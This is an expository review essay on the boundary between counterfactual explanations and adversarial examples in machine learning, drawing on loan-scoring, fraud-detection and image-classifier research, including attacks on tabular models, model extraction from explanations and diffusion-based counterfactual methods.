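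They showed 40 people the altered images mixed with unaltered digits. When the program kept the number of changed pixels small, people gave 55 of the 100 altered images a new label. When it could instead change every pixel by up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, they gave 37 a new label. One of the researchers then made 50 images by hand within the same limit, and people gave 88 per cent of those a new label.

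One of the models they tested had a mathematical proof that, for 87 per cent of the standard test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make it give a wrong label. On the 100 images that the program had altered within this limit, the model gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, but matched people's new labels only 63 per cent of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels 12 per cent of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the original label even for images that people would now label differently. Models trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often, and a network with no defences agreed with people more often than any of the robust models.

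By Freiesleben's definitions, these images are neither counterfactuals nor adversarial examples, because the model's output hasn't changed and so they aren't alternatives. This is odd if error is what matters, since the images are near the original, the model gets them wrong, and an attacker could use them. The bank applicant with €19,000 of income and €10,000 of savings is in the same position, since they would repay and the bank still refuses them. The error region definition includes both cases. Freiesleben could include them too by no longer requiring a flip, but adversarial examples would then differ from counterfactuals more sharply than Freiesleben claims, and a search for a flip would never find these cases.

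### Using size instead of error

*Counterfactual Training* explicitly rejects error as the distinguishing feature and uses the size of the change instead. It counts any point that its search passes through as an adversarial example, as long as no single feature has changed by more than ε. This is convenient because a program can measure the change without a label. But the search may not have reached the decision boundary at that point, so the "adversarial example" can be an input that the model still classifies correctly.

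A small change that alters a model's prediction must cause an error only if small changes never alter the true label, and Tramèr and colleagues show that they sometimes do. They cite a change of at most 16 out of 255 per pixel that makes a picture of a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Random noise of the same size has no meaning to people.

A better distance function won't easily solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance that always puts inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any input correctly by finding the nearest example.

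But checking for error requires true labels, which Freiesleben admits are "either expensive to obtain or simply unknown". Kaushik and colleagues paid $10,778 to have people edit and check a few thousand texts. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) says the error region definition typically can't be measured, because altered inputs usually come without labels. It instead compares the model's output on the altered input with the true label of the original input. Freiesleben suggests that causal knowledge might one day replace the labels.

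*Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) also doesn't require an adversarial example to be an error. It distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples only by how well the altered input fits the distribution of real data, which must be high for a counterfactual and low for an adversarial example. Under this definition, a realistic photograph that the model gets wrong could not be an adversarial example, though Freiesleben thinks the most dangerous adversarial examples are realistic inputs unlike any in the training data.

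A model can be wrong about an input even if nobody has checked, so the difficulty of obtaining labels doesn't refute Freiesleben's definition. But it does make the definition less useful, because nobody can tell from the model alone whether a search has returned an adversarial example.

### Loans, where the truth is disputed

Browne and Swift raise a more basic problem. When a model labels a photograph as a tennis ball, we can check the label by looking at the photograph. But they argue that when a bank, an employer or a court acts on a model's output, the output determines what happens, and "there is no independent ground truth outside the algorithmic decision". If so, a loan decision can't be an error in Freiesleben's sense, and no loan form, including the one with the two extra pets, can be an adversarial example.

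This goes too far for loans, because whether someone would repay doesn't depend on the bank's decision alone. But the bank never finds out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, so their true labels exist but can't be observed. For hiring and promotion decisions, people may not even agree on what the true label would be.

As a practical solution, Leemann and colleagues treat the decision of a bank's staff as the true label. They assume that the staff make the final decision with the help of a model's score, partly because European law restricts fully automated decisions. If an applicant follows advice that changes the model's output but not the staff's decision, the effort is wasted. Following Freiesleben, Leemann and colleagues call such advice adversarial, and they look for advice that would change both decisions. In their experiments, the choice of model often mattered more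 than whether the advice came from a method designed for attacks or for recourse. A weakness of this solution is that the staff see the model's score before they decide, so if they always follow it, the model can never be wrong by this definition.

The false salary in the table is a harder case for Freiesleben. One applicant really earns €5,000 more than before and another only claims to, but they submit identical forms. Freiesleben assigns the true label to the form, and people who match the form usually repay, so on this view approval is correct both times. The corrupted instance definition handles this case better because it compares the bank's decision with the facts about the actual applicant, and the liar would not repay. Freiesleben can call the extra pets adversarial only because owning pets doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. If people lie about something that does affect repayment,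 the altered form looks like a good counterfactual.

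## The view that the difference lies in purpose

Several writers distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by their purpose. On this view, people give counterfactual explanations to inform a person and make adversarial examples to deceive a system. The distinction is like that between an honest loan applicant and a liar who submit identical forms with different aims.

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* describes adversarial examples as counterfactuals "with the aim to deceive the model, not interpret it". *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues, 2018) says that adversarial examples serve to flip a decision, whereas counterfactuals tell someone how their record would have to change. SLDS LMU's teaching slides, *Adversarial Examples and Counterfactual Explanations*, say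 that adversarial examples hide the change to the input, while counterfactual explanations highlight it.

Verma and colleagues call the two terms "not interchangeable" because counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples have different aims, and therefore different requirements. An attacker often wants an input far beyond the decision boundary, so that the model is confidently wrong, and wants the change to go unnoticed. An applicant who uses a counterfactual explanation as advice wants to cross the boundary with as little effort as possible, and needs to see what to change. The advice should also be realistic and actionable, which Verma and colleagues say attackers rarely worry about.

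Knowing which features can change isn't enough to make an explanation actionable. A credit score, for example, can change only as a result of something else, such as paying off a debt, so "raise your credit score" doesn't tell an applicant what to do. People also differ in what they can manage, so Mc Grath and colleagues find the 20 approved applicants most similar to a refused applicant and favour changes to the features on which they differ from that applicant.

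Counterfactuals can also explain loan approvals, by showing successful applicants how much worse their finances could get before the bank would refuse them. This use fits well with the view that the difference lies in purpose, because these applicants have no reason to want the decision changed.

### One change, two uses

Freiesleben accepts that people usually want different things from explanations and attacks, but denies that this difference can define them, because intent is not a property of an input. An applicant may ask for an explanation to learn how to cheat, and will then prefer a change that the bank won't notice. An attacker may want a realistic change because it attracts less attention. An engineer looking for faults can use either. Freiesleben calls the difference between flipping and explaining one of presentation.

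One of Molnar's examples illustrates the same point. Someone sticks a picture on a stop sign. The picture looks like a little dirt to people, but it makes a self-driving car ignore the sign. The car would also have ignored the sign if real dirt had formed the same pattern.

Two groups working on the German Credit data for different purposes proposed very similar changes to applicants' details. In *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, Sokol and Flach (2019) trained a decision tree on the dataset and used it to generate explanations. According to one, the bank would have accepted a refused applicant if their savings account had held more than £100, if they had had no savings account, or if the account's status had been unknown. Sokol and Flach present this as a way of finding faults, since the model apparently treats no savings more favourably than modest savings. But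 they point out that an applicant could also use it to game the model, and they see only a "fine line" between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples.

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) looked for attacks on another model trained on the same data. One attack changed only the status of the applicant's current account, which went from a balance of under 200 marks to no account, according to the dataset's key. The estimated risk fell from 0.275 to 0.127, and the model accepted the application. If a bank had written to the applicant that this change would have led to acceptance, the message would have been a counterfactual explanation.

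The objection is weaker against the purpose view as an account of explaining. Freiesleben's own definition of a counterfactual explanation requires a presentation that a person can understand, and people present things for a purpose. Someone can use the same altered form to explain or to attack, so purpose can distinguish those two acts, but we can't use it to tell which of two altered forms is the adversarial example.

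### Attacks on loan and fraud models

A loan form has too few entries for attackers to hide a change by spreading it across them, so they need another way to avoid notice. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, imagine a refused customer who puts false information on the form. An expert who reviews it will check most closely the features that seem important, such as income. The attacker should therefore change a feature that seems unimportant, such as the number of pets.

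To measure how noticeable a change is, Ballet and colleagues give each feature a weight v for how likely the expert is to check it. If the features change by r₁, r₂ and so on, the change has the size

√((v₁r₁)² + (v₂r₂)² + …).

Their program, LowProFool, minimises a penalty for missing the wanted decision plus λ times the weighted size of the change. It changes the form in small steps and keeps each feature within the range found in the data. It then returns the form with the smallest weighted change among those that flipped the decision along the way. The table compares it with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest unweighted change.

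| Dataset | LowProFool's success rate | Average change: LowProFool / DeepFool | Weighted change: LowProFool / DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% | 0.344 / 0.210 | 0.039 / 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 86% | 0.061 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 97% | 0.710 / 0.500 | 0.210 / 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94% | 0.124 / 0.107 | 0.014 / 0.024 |

LowProFool changes the forms more than DeepFool does, but in places where an expert should be less likely to look. It is unknown whether a real expert would miss the changes. Ballet and colleagues set the weights by how strongly each feature correlates with the outcome, and did not show the forms to anyone. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) notes that no one had compared the proposed measures of imperceptibility for such data with each other or tested them on people. The changes are also hard to call slight on Australian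 Credit, where the average weighted change was nearly four times the distance from an application to its nearest neighbour in the data.

Mc Grath and colleagues had weighted the features of loan applications a year earlier, but in the opposite direction. They penalized changes to important features less, because changes to a few important features are easier to understand than changes to many unimportant ones. On 5,000 applications, this cut the average number of features in a counterfactual from 4.86 to 3.95 for logistic regression, but only from 8.88 to 8.34 for a neural network. So purpose does affect which distance people choose, and therefore which changes they find.

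Cartella and colleagues adapted attacks to fraud detection, where investigators check suspicious transactions by hand. They separated how much the model relies on a feature from whether a person checks it, which Ballet and colleagues had combined. Their distance function gives the least weight to changes in features that the model relies on heavily and nobody checks.

Cartella and colleagues report results for the German Credit dataset, with risky loan applications standing in for fraud. The model rejected any application with an estimated risk above 0.192. Standard attack software assumes a threshold of 0.5, so it stopped too early and every attack failed. With the right threshold, all three attacks they tried succeeded on every application. Many of the altered applications contained impossible values, such as negative counts, until the program corrected them. The next table shows how many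 changes the attacks made, across all the applications, to the ten fields that they assumed investigators would check.

| Attack | Impossible values before correction | Checked fields changed, ordinary distance | Checked fields changed, new distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 47.6% | 592 | 214 |
| HopSkipJump | 87.0% | 554 | 465 |
| ZOO | 1.6% | 159 | 133 |

With the new distance, one attack changed 64 per cent fewer checked fields, but the other two changed only about 16 per cent fewer. The choice of attack mattered more, since ZOO with the ordinary distance changed fewer checked fields than Boundary did with the new one.

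Cartella and colleagues also used their own model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then tried them on an unnamed fraud detection system in commercial use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six automatically, without an investigator seeing them. That is a low rate, but a fraudster can try more than once. Companies can defend themselves by training their detectors on such attacks. According to *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), this can prevent performance drops of about 30 per cent under moderate attacks on a fraud detector, and reduces performance by less than 7 per cent when nobody attacks.

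These attacks meet several of the requirements thought to be specific to explanations. Cartella and colleagues, in their final experiments, stopped the program from changing an applicant's age, credit history, guarantors, or personal status and sex. A method for giving recourse would protect most of the same features. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* lists other attacks that account for the cost of each change or the relations between features, though it found only one earlier attack that fully respected those relations. The remaining difference is that an attacker can change anything the form allows them to misreport, while an applicant seeking recourse has to actually make the change.

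### Explanations that give the model away

Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly because a company could provide them without revealing its model. Sokol and Flach doubt that it could, because a counterfactual shows where the decision boundary is. For a decision tree, it reveals the exact thresholds at which the tree splits. One explanation they generated for a credit-risk model contained four thresholds.

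A single explanation can reveal a linear model completely. Suppose the bank that scores applicants by 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 tells the applicant with €10,000 of income and €10,000 of savings to add €3,600 to their income and €4,800 to their savings. If the applicant knows that the bank uses straight-line distance, they know that this change is at right angles to the boundary. The boundary must therefore be 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, and the applicant can predict every decision the bank will make.

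A sparse explanation reveals less. If the bank uses the plain sum, it tells this applicant only to save €7,500 more, which reveals a single point on the boundary. But if it tells another applicant, with €20,000 of income and €5,000 of savings, to save €5,000 more, the two applicants can draw a line through their two points and recover the same boundary. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) addresses this problem of reconstructing linear models.

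Sokol and Flach asked how many explanations it would take to steal a model. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs measured this for neural networks in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020). Their attacker sends in records, receives a decision and a counterfactual for each, and trains a new network on the records and counterfactuals. The table shows how often the copy agreed with the original on new cases when the attacker knew what typical records looked like.

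| Dataset | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 89% | 92% | 94–95% |
| COMPAS | 87–89% | 90–91% | 92–94% |
| Default Credit | 97% | 98% | 98–99% |

Each query gives the attacker one example on each side of the boundary, so the copy learns about both classes equally. The attacker didn't need to know what kind of network the original was. Knowing the data mattered more, since on the Adult dataset an attacker who sent random records reached only 84 to 86 per cent after 1,000 queries.

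Aïvodji and colleagues also found that copying a model from its decisions alone worked much worse, with 81 per cent agreement on Adult after 8,059 queries. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of using counterfactuals, because the copy made from decisions alone may have put everyone in the lower income bracket. It predicted people's true bracket 76.06 per cent of the time, and about 76 per cent of the people in Adult are in the lower one. But the 94 per cent agreement achieved with counterfactuals is far higher than such a copy could reach, so the counterfactuals did reveal a great deal about the model.

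The copies were better when the counterfactuals were closer to the original record and when the attacker received several different ones for each query. Applicants also want close and varied counterfactuals. Once attackers have a copy, they can search it for changes that work, without sending the bank anything, as Cartella and colleagues did with their own model. Limiting the number of queries may not help, because 250 ordinary-looking queries from several accounts are hard to recognise as an attack. A bank that explains only real refusals to real applicants is less exposed than one with an online calculator that anyone can use.

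### Gaming and improvement

A better version of the purpose view asks what a change does for the person, whatever anyone intends by it. Suppose a borrower repays if they have savings of at least €10,000. The bank's model has learned from past loans that people with savings also tend to collect supermarket loyalty cards. It approves an application if

savings in thousands of euros + 2 × number of loyalty cards ≥ 12.

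A bank refuses an applicant who has €8,000 in savings and one card, which gives a score of 10. Saving €2,000 more or taking out a second card would raise the score to 12, and the bank would approve them. They will repay if they save more, but still can't if they take out the card. If €1,000 and one card each count as one unit of change, the second card is at distance 1 and the extra savings are at distance 2, so the card is the nearest counterfactual. Under straight-line distance, the nearest counterfactual is €400 more in savings and 0.8 of a card, which also leaves the applicant unable to repay.

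Nobody has tried to deceive anyone. The applicant really has the second loyalty card, and may have taken it out because the bank's explanation suggested it. The change is also small, sparse, realistic and actionable, and a loyalty card is easy to understand. But taking out the card only games the model, whereas saving more would improve the applicant's position.

*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) considers recourse in terms of its purpose. The summary of Freiesleben's doctoral thesis says that recommendations should help people "improve their qualification rather than to game the predictor". It also describes adversarial examples as counterfactual explanations "that alter the prediction but not the underlying target variable". This description also fits adversarial images, since faint noise changes the model's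 output but not what the image shows.

The description in the thesis differs slightly from Freiesleben's earlier definition, which requires the model to get the altered input wrong. The table compares the two.

| Applicant | Change that leads to approval | Is the model wrong about the new form? | Does the applicant become able to repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €8,000, one card | saves €2,000 more | no | yes |
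| €8,000, one card | takes out a second card | yes | no |
| €8,000, one card | falsely reports €10,000 | no | no |
| €11,000, no card | takes out a card | no | no, because they already could |

The earlier definition handled the false report badly, but asking about improvement gives the right answer, because lying adds nothing to the applicant's savings. The last row, however, is a problem for the description in the thesis. The bank was wrong to refuse this applicant, and the card corrects that mistake. Since the card changes the prediction but not the target, it is adversarial under that description, even though it leaves everyone better off.

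One test that fits all four rows is whether the applicant can actually repay the approved loan after the change. For advice to be good, the bank must also approve the loan. Someone with €8,000 and no card who saves another €2,000 becomes able to repay, but the bank still refuses them because they score only 10.

Gaming also tends to stop working. If many refused applicants take out a second card, cards will no longer indicate savings, and the bank will give cards less weight when it next retrains its model. Advice to save more is likely to work for longer, because savings enable people to repay.

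### Recourse as a causal question

An action's effects determine whether it improves someone's position, but a counterfactual describes only how the model would treat a different application. By the time Freiesleben's loan applicant has raised her salary and paid off a loan, she may be five years older, and the model may refuse her because of her age.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) therefore shifts the search from the nearest altered form to the smallest intervention. An intervention changes one feature, and the features that depend on it change as a result. At the bank that scores applicants by 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, the counterfactual that changes only income raises our applicant's income by €10,000. The table shows the increase the applicant needs if savings respond to income.

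| What happens to savings when income rises by €10,000 | Extra income needed |
|---|---|
| no change | €10,000 |
| rise by €2,500 | €7,500 |
| fall by €2,500, because the better job is in a more expensive city | €15,000 |

In the last case, an applicant who followed the counterfactual and earned €10,000 more would still score −1, and the bank would refuse them again.

We can use interventions to predict how an action will change the form, but the smallest intervention that flips a decision may still be getting a loyalty card. To rule this out, we also need to know what causes people to repay. Freiesleben suggests using this causal knowledge to define error without true labels. Adversarial examples would then be small changes in causally irrelevant features that unjustly influence the prediction.

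The proposal correctly classifies the second loyalty card, but it misses some errors. Consider an applicant with €7,000 and two cards, who scores 11 and can't repay. If they save €1,000 more, they score 12 and the bank approves them, though they are still €2,000 short of the savings they would need to repay. The proposal misses this error because the only feature that changed, savings, does affect repayment. To recognise the error, we need to know how much a borrower must have saved, not just that savings matter. Freiesleben offers the idea only as a roadmap, and admits that causal models are extremely difficult to obtain and may be the wrong tool for pixels.

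The accounts therefore need different amounts of causal knowledge.

| Question | What we need to know | In the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Will this action flip the decision? | how the features affect one another | how savings respond to income |
| Did only irrelevant features change? | which features affect repayment | savings do and loyalty cards don't |
| Will this action enable the person to repay? | how much each feature affects repayment | €10,000 of savings is enough |

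Lending records often can't supply this knowledge. The bank's records show that people with more loyalty cards save more and repay more often. That could be because savers collect cards, or because the discounts help people to save. In the second case, taking out a card would be good advice. The records and the economics of the loan are the same in both cases. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt proved in 2020 that any procedure for designing models that reward improvement over gaming has to solve a problem of causal inference. The bank could find out whether the cards help people to save by giving them to some customers at random and seeing whether those customers save more.

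Partial causal knowledge can still be useful. Verma and colleagues found that most methods that respect causal relations need a complete causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which, but that one method could work with a partial graph. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) uses probabilities to handle the uncertainty. Suppose the bank knows only that people save between 10 and 40 per cent of any extra income, with every rate in that range equally likely. Earning €7,500 more would then be enough for half of the applicants like ours, and earning €8,900 more would be enough for all of them. The bank can recommend the smaller increase or the safer one, and tell the applicant which it is.

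More recent work also aims to fit recourse to individuals and provide it to many people. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reconsiders personalisation and cites CARMA, a framework by Ayan Majumdar and Isabel Valera for generating causal recommendations at scale. Better personalisation helps an applicant who can't save more but could earn more, though it doesn't establish whether earning more, or holding another card, would help them repay.

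A bank without that evidence can still leave loyalty cards out of its advice, since it takes little causal knowledge to doubt that having a card helps someone repay a loan. But if the bank tells an applicant only to save more, the applicant won't learn that the model takes loyalty cards into account, and so can't object to their use.

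## Whether requiring realistic inputs separates the two

A second loyalty card is as realistic as extra savings, so a bank that asks only for realistic changes may still recommend it. The best-known adversarial examples are less realistic, because a camera is unlikely to produce the faint pattern that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Wachter and her co-authors gave this lack of realism as a reason why such images explain little. Many later researchers hold that a counterfactual must be plausible, meaning that it resembles cases that really occur, and that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. If both claims are true, a search that stays on the manifold should find counterfactuals and no adversarial examples.

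### How attacks leave the manifold

Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of photographs lies, which makes the claim about adversarial examples hard to check. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided this problem by building a dataset whose manifold they knew. Their program draws the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifts, shears, scales and rotates them within set limits. The manifold is the set of all images the program can draw.

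Stutz and colleagues trained networks to read the letters, then attacked them by changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For each successful attack, they looked for the most similar image that the program could have drawn of the same letter in the same typeface. This was nearly always the original image, so the attacks had moved the images almost at right angles to the manifold. They got the same result with handwritten characters, although there they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

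A well-trained network makes few errors on realistic images, so its error hardly changes along the manifold of these images. The gradient, which most attacks follow, must then point away from the manifold. This reasoning fails wherever the network does make mistakes on realistic images.

### Justified and unjustified counterfactuals

For tables of data, we can measure plausibility by how close a counterfactual comes to a real case. In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) find the nearest training case that the model correctly puts in the same class as the counterfactual. They divide the counterfactual's distance to that case by the case's distance to its own nearest neighbour in the class. A score near 1 means the counterfactual is about as isolated as a real case. On measurements of iris flowers, two methods explained the same prediction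 with counterfactuals that scored 0.82 and 12.98.

A counterfactual can be close to real cases and still depend on an accident of the model. A classifier sometimes assigns a small pocket of inputs to one class although all the training cases around it belong to another. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, therefore propose a second test. They call a counterfactual e justified if some training case a meets two conditions:

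- the model classifies a correctly, and puts it in the same class as e;
- a continuous path joins a to e without leaving that class.

A program can't check every point on a path, so it looks for a chain of inputs from e to a. Each step must be shorter than a small distance ε, and the model must put every input in the chain in the same class.

To find out how common unjustified counterfactuals are, Laugel and colleagues draw a ball around an input, just large enough to reach the nearest correctly classified training case of another class. They fill the ball with random inputs, keep those the model puts in that class, and link any two less than ε apart. Inputs in the same group as the training case are justified. They then search further out to see whether the remaining groups connect to another training case.

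They then tested three methods for generating counterfactuals, using only the riskier inputs, for which more than a quarter of the sampled alternatives were unjustified.

| Data and model | Inputs with unjustified alternatives nearby | Justified counterfactuals for the riskier inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 41% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons, random forest | 37% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 84–100% |
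| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 93–100% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 94–98% |

Ordinary methods therefore failed the test for up to 37 per cent of the riskier inputs, but the highest failure rates were on two simple demonstration datasets. On the recidivism data, most people had unjustified alternatives nearby, yet the methods returned one at most 6 per cent of the time. The method that looks for the nearest alternative in a straight line did worst or tied for worst on every dataset. The method that changes as few features as possible did best or tied for best, probably because it tends to move further from the original, past the pockets.

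Justification doesn't exclude adversarial examples, though. With a linear score function, a straight line joins any two inputs in the same class without crossing the boundary, so every counterfactual is justified as long as the model gets one training case in that class right. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals. But the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked misclassified 99 per cent of altered 3s and 7s, and all of those misclassified images would count as justified. The path only has to stay within a class, so it can run through images that look like static. Laugel and colleagues also report that adversarial examples seemed to pass the test in their ongoing experiments.

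A stricter approach is to use only real cases. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, explain a prediction by showing the nearest training case with a different label. They also propose withholding the explanation where the model has seen too little data. A real case is realistic, and if the model classifies it correctly, it can't be an adversarial example in Freiesleben's sense. But the nearest approved applicant may differ from a refused one in many ways, most of them irrelevant to the decision. The method also selects cases by their training label, so the model may misclassify the chosen case and give both cases the same output.

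### An attack through a diffusion model

Real photographs of the same face with and without a smile are rare, so researchers mostly make image counterfactuals with generators, which are networks trained to produce realistic images. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) present ACE, a method that turns an ordinary adversarial attack into an explanation using a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps.

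Suppose a classifier labels a portrait "not smiling" and we want to know what would make it answer "smiling".

1. The program adds a little noise to the portrait and has the diffusion model remove it. On CelebA, a large set of portraits of celebrities, this takes 5 steps out of a possible 50.
2. It gives the cleaned portrait to the classifier and measures how far the output is from "smiling".
3. It works out how each pixel of the uncleaned portrait affects that result, through both the classifier and the cleaning, and adjusts the pixels. It repeats the first three steps 50 times.
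4. It marks the areas that have changed most and restores the original everywhere else. The diffusion model redraws the marked areas so that they blend in.

The first three steps minimise

L(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x),

where F is the cleaning, y′ is the wanted class and L measures how far the classifier is from choosing it. Without F, this would be a standard attack. The cleaning removes faint patterns before they reach the classifier, so they no longer help to flip its output, while a raised corner of the mouth survives. The classifier itself stays as it was. Boreiko and colleagues needed a robust model to get readable changes, but ACE is meant to work on any classifier.

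Jeanneret and colleagues compared ACE with DiME, their own earlier method. They measured realism with a standard score that compares the statistics of two sets of images. Comparing counterfactuals with their own originals makes this score look better than it should, because each pair shares most of its pixels. They therefore compared counterfactuals made from half of the photographs with the originals in the other half. They also used other networks to estimate how many facial attributes had changed and how similar each counterfactual face was to the original.

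| CelebA | Distance from real photographs | Attributes changed | Similarity of the faces (1 is identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, DiME | 4.89 | 3.72 | 0.729 |
| Smile, ACE | 3.97 | 2.94 | 0.874 |
| Age, DiME | 5.89 | 3.13 | 0.671 |
| Age, ACE | 4.12 | 3.20 | 0.782 |

ACE flipped the output for more than 99 per cent of these portraits. On ImageNet, with pairs such as zebras and sorrel horses, it succeeded for 47 to 97 per cent of images, depending on the pair and the distance function. None of these measures shows whether a person can see what changed, and a high similarity score may mean that they can't. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, methods that repeatedly follow a classifier's gradient, as ACE does, often produce adversarial noise instead of meaningful changes.

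### Steering the attack towards causes

ACE also sometimes darkened women's chins when making them look older, apparently because older men in the photographs more often have beards. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CECAS, a method meant to prevent such changes. CECAS trains a network to split the classifier's internal representation of an image into factors that determine the true label and spurious factors that merely tend to accompany it. It also trains a small extra classifier to predict the label from the spurious factors alone. It then penalizes the attack, with weight α, whenever a change to the image alters the extra classifier's output.

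| Dataset | Flips, ACE | Flips, CECAS | Distance from real images, ACE | Distance from real images, CECAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, smile | 77.5% | 97.9% | 38.2 | 26.6 |
| Portraits, age | 63.5% | 96.2% | 34.0 | 27.8 |
| Sorrel and zebra | 76.7% | 93.3% | 124.7 | 116.3 |
| Cougar and cheetah | 76.7% | 100% | 147.8 | 137.9 |
| Persian and Egyptian cat | 80.0% | 83.3% | 227.1 | 215.1 |

The gain on portraits is probably smaller than it looks, because Jeanneret and colleagues reported that ACE changed the classifier's decision on at least 95 per cent of portraits from the same high-resolution collection.

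As α increases, CECAS flips fewer images. Qiao and colleagues conclude that many of the flips at low α came from spurious factors. If so, the classifier responds to those factors, and a method that holds them fixed hides this. For example, a dark patch on a woman's chin may accurately show what the classifier treats as a sign of age, even though it depicts ageing poorly.

The newest method, from *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, changes an image without using gradients. It converts the image into the internal representation of a large pretrained vision model, then moves that representation along a single learned direction, such as "rail tracks", but no further than the data support. A diffusion model turns the result back into an image. The method is up to 2,000 times faster than earlier ones. Because each image changes along only one direction,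 a person can compare how different directions affect the classifier.

### Realistic adversarial examples

Jeanneret and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that requiring realistic inputs doesn't exclude adversarial examples. In their counterfactuals, their method, ACE, often raised people's cheekbones to change the classifier's output to "smiling". They then photographed someone with high cheekbones who wasn't smiling, and the classifier labelled this real photograph "smiling". Red make-up on the cheeks increased the classifier's confidence. They call such cases "natural adversarial examples".

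Stutz and colleagues looked for such errors systematically. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as a realistic altered input that the model gets wrong, although its original label is still the most probable one. Their dataset of letters was drawn by a program, and they changed only the settings that shift, shear, scale and rotate each letter. A tilted B drawn this way is still a B, so the altered images are certain to be realistic and to keep their true labels. In their tests, networks misread some of these images too, though such errors were much harder to produce than ordinary adversarial examples.

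Handwriting, clothes and faces required training a separate generator for each class, so that a search starting from an 8 would produce only 8s. Some of the resulting errors were easy to understand, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. The faces were often unconvincing, so they are weaker evidence.

They also trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and tested each one with both on-manifold and ordinary attacks. With more training images, the networks made fewer errors on new images, and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. Ordinary attacks worked about as well as before, and against one type of network they succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time, however accurate the network was. On-manifold adversarial examples are therefore much like a model's ordinary mistakes, except that someone has searched for them. Requiring realistic inputs excludes the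 adversarial examples that more data did little to prevent, but still allows on-manifold ones, which become rarer as the model improves.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, looked for realistic attacks because they thought these would reveal more about a classifier than noise does. Their method, NAE, alters an image's code instead of its pixels. For handwritten digits, the code is a list of 64 numbers. They attacked a random forest with 90.5 per cent accuracy and LeNet, a neural network with 98.7 per cent accuracy.

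| | Random forest | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average change to the code | 1.24 | 1.61 |
| Needed the larger change of the two | 22% | 78% |
| People said the result looked handwritten | 88% | 71% |
| People said the result was closer to the original | 87% | 13% |

The first two rows cover 100 digits, and the last two come from a small study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question. In that study, people judged these changes more natural than those made by the fast gradient sign method 78 per cent of the time. Realistic attacks therefore exist, but attacks on the more accurate classifier required larger and less natural changes.

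Zhao and colleagues did the same with sentences. A classifier correctly labeled "The man is walking his dog" as contradicting the statement that a man in shorts is grilling. When they changed the sentence to "The man is walking by the dog", the classifier labeled it as following from that statement. The new sentence is also good English, so requiring realistic inputs would not rule it out.

Some of Zhao and colleagues' other examples aren't errors. In one, the program changed a classifier's answer from "church" to "tower" by turning a tree into a tower, which makes "tower" a reasonable answer. They don't check the true label and admit that it sometimes changes, so their search returns both mistakes and good counterfactuals. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that some methods for counterfactual explanations also keep their search on the data manifold. *Adversarial attacks to image classification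 systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) also searches a generator's codes to find attacks, repeatedly varying the codes and selecting the most promising ones.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that a classifier's output can have small, accidental bumps along the manifold as well as away from it. A search for the smallest realistic change may stop at one of these bumps, and they say that ACE, DiME and similar methods have no way to prevent this. Their method trains a second, smoother model to imitate the classifier and follows the second model's gradient until the original classifier changes its prediction. This helps find changes to which the classifier responds consistently, but it also steers the search away from the bumps, which are part of how the classifier behaves.

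### What the generator adds

A realistic image may reflect the generator more than the classifier. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), such an image can reflect the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned about how images look, and accidents of the search. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) reports that explanations from methods aiming at realism often don't match how the model decides.

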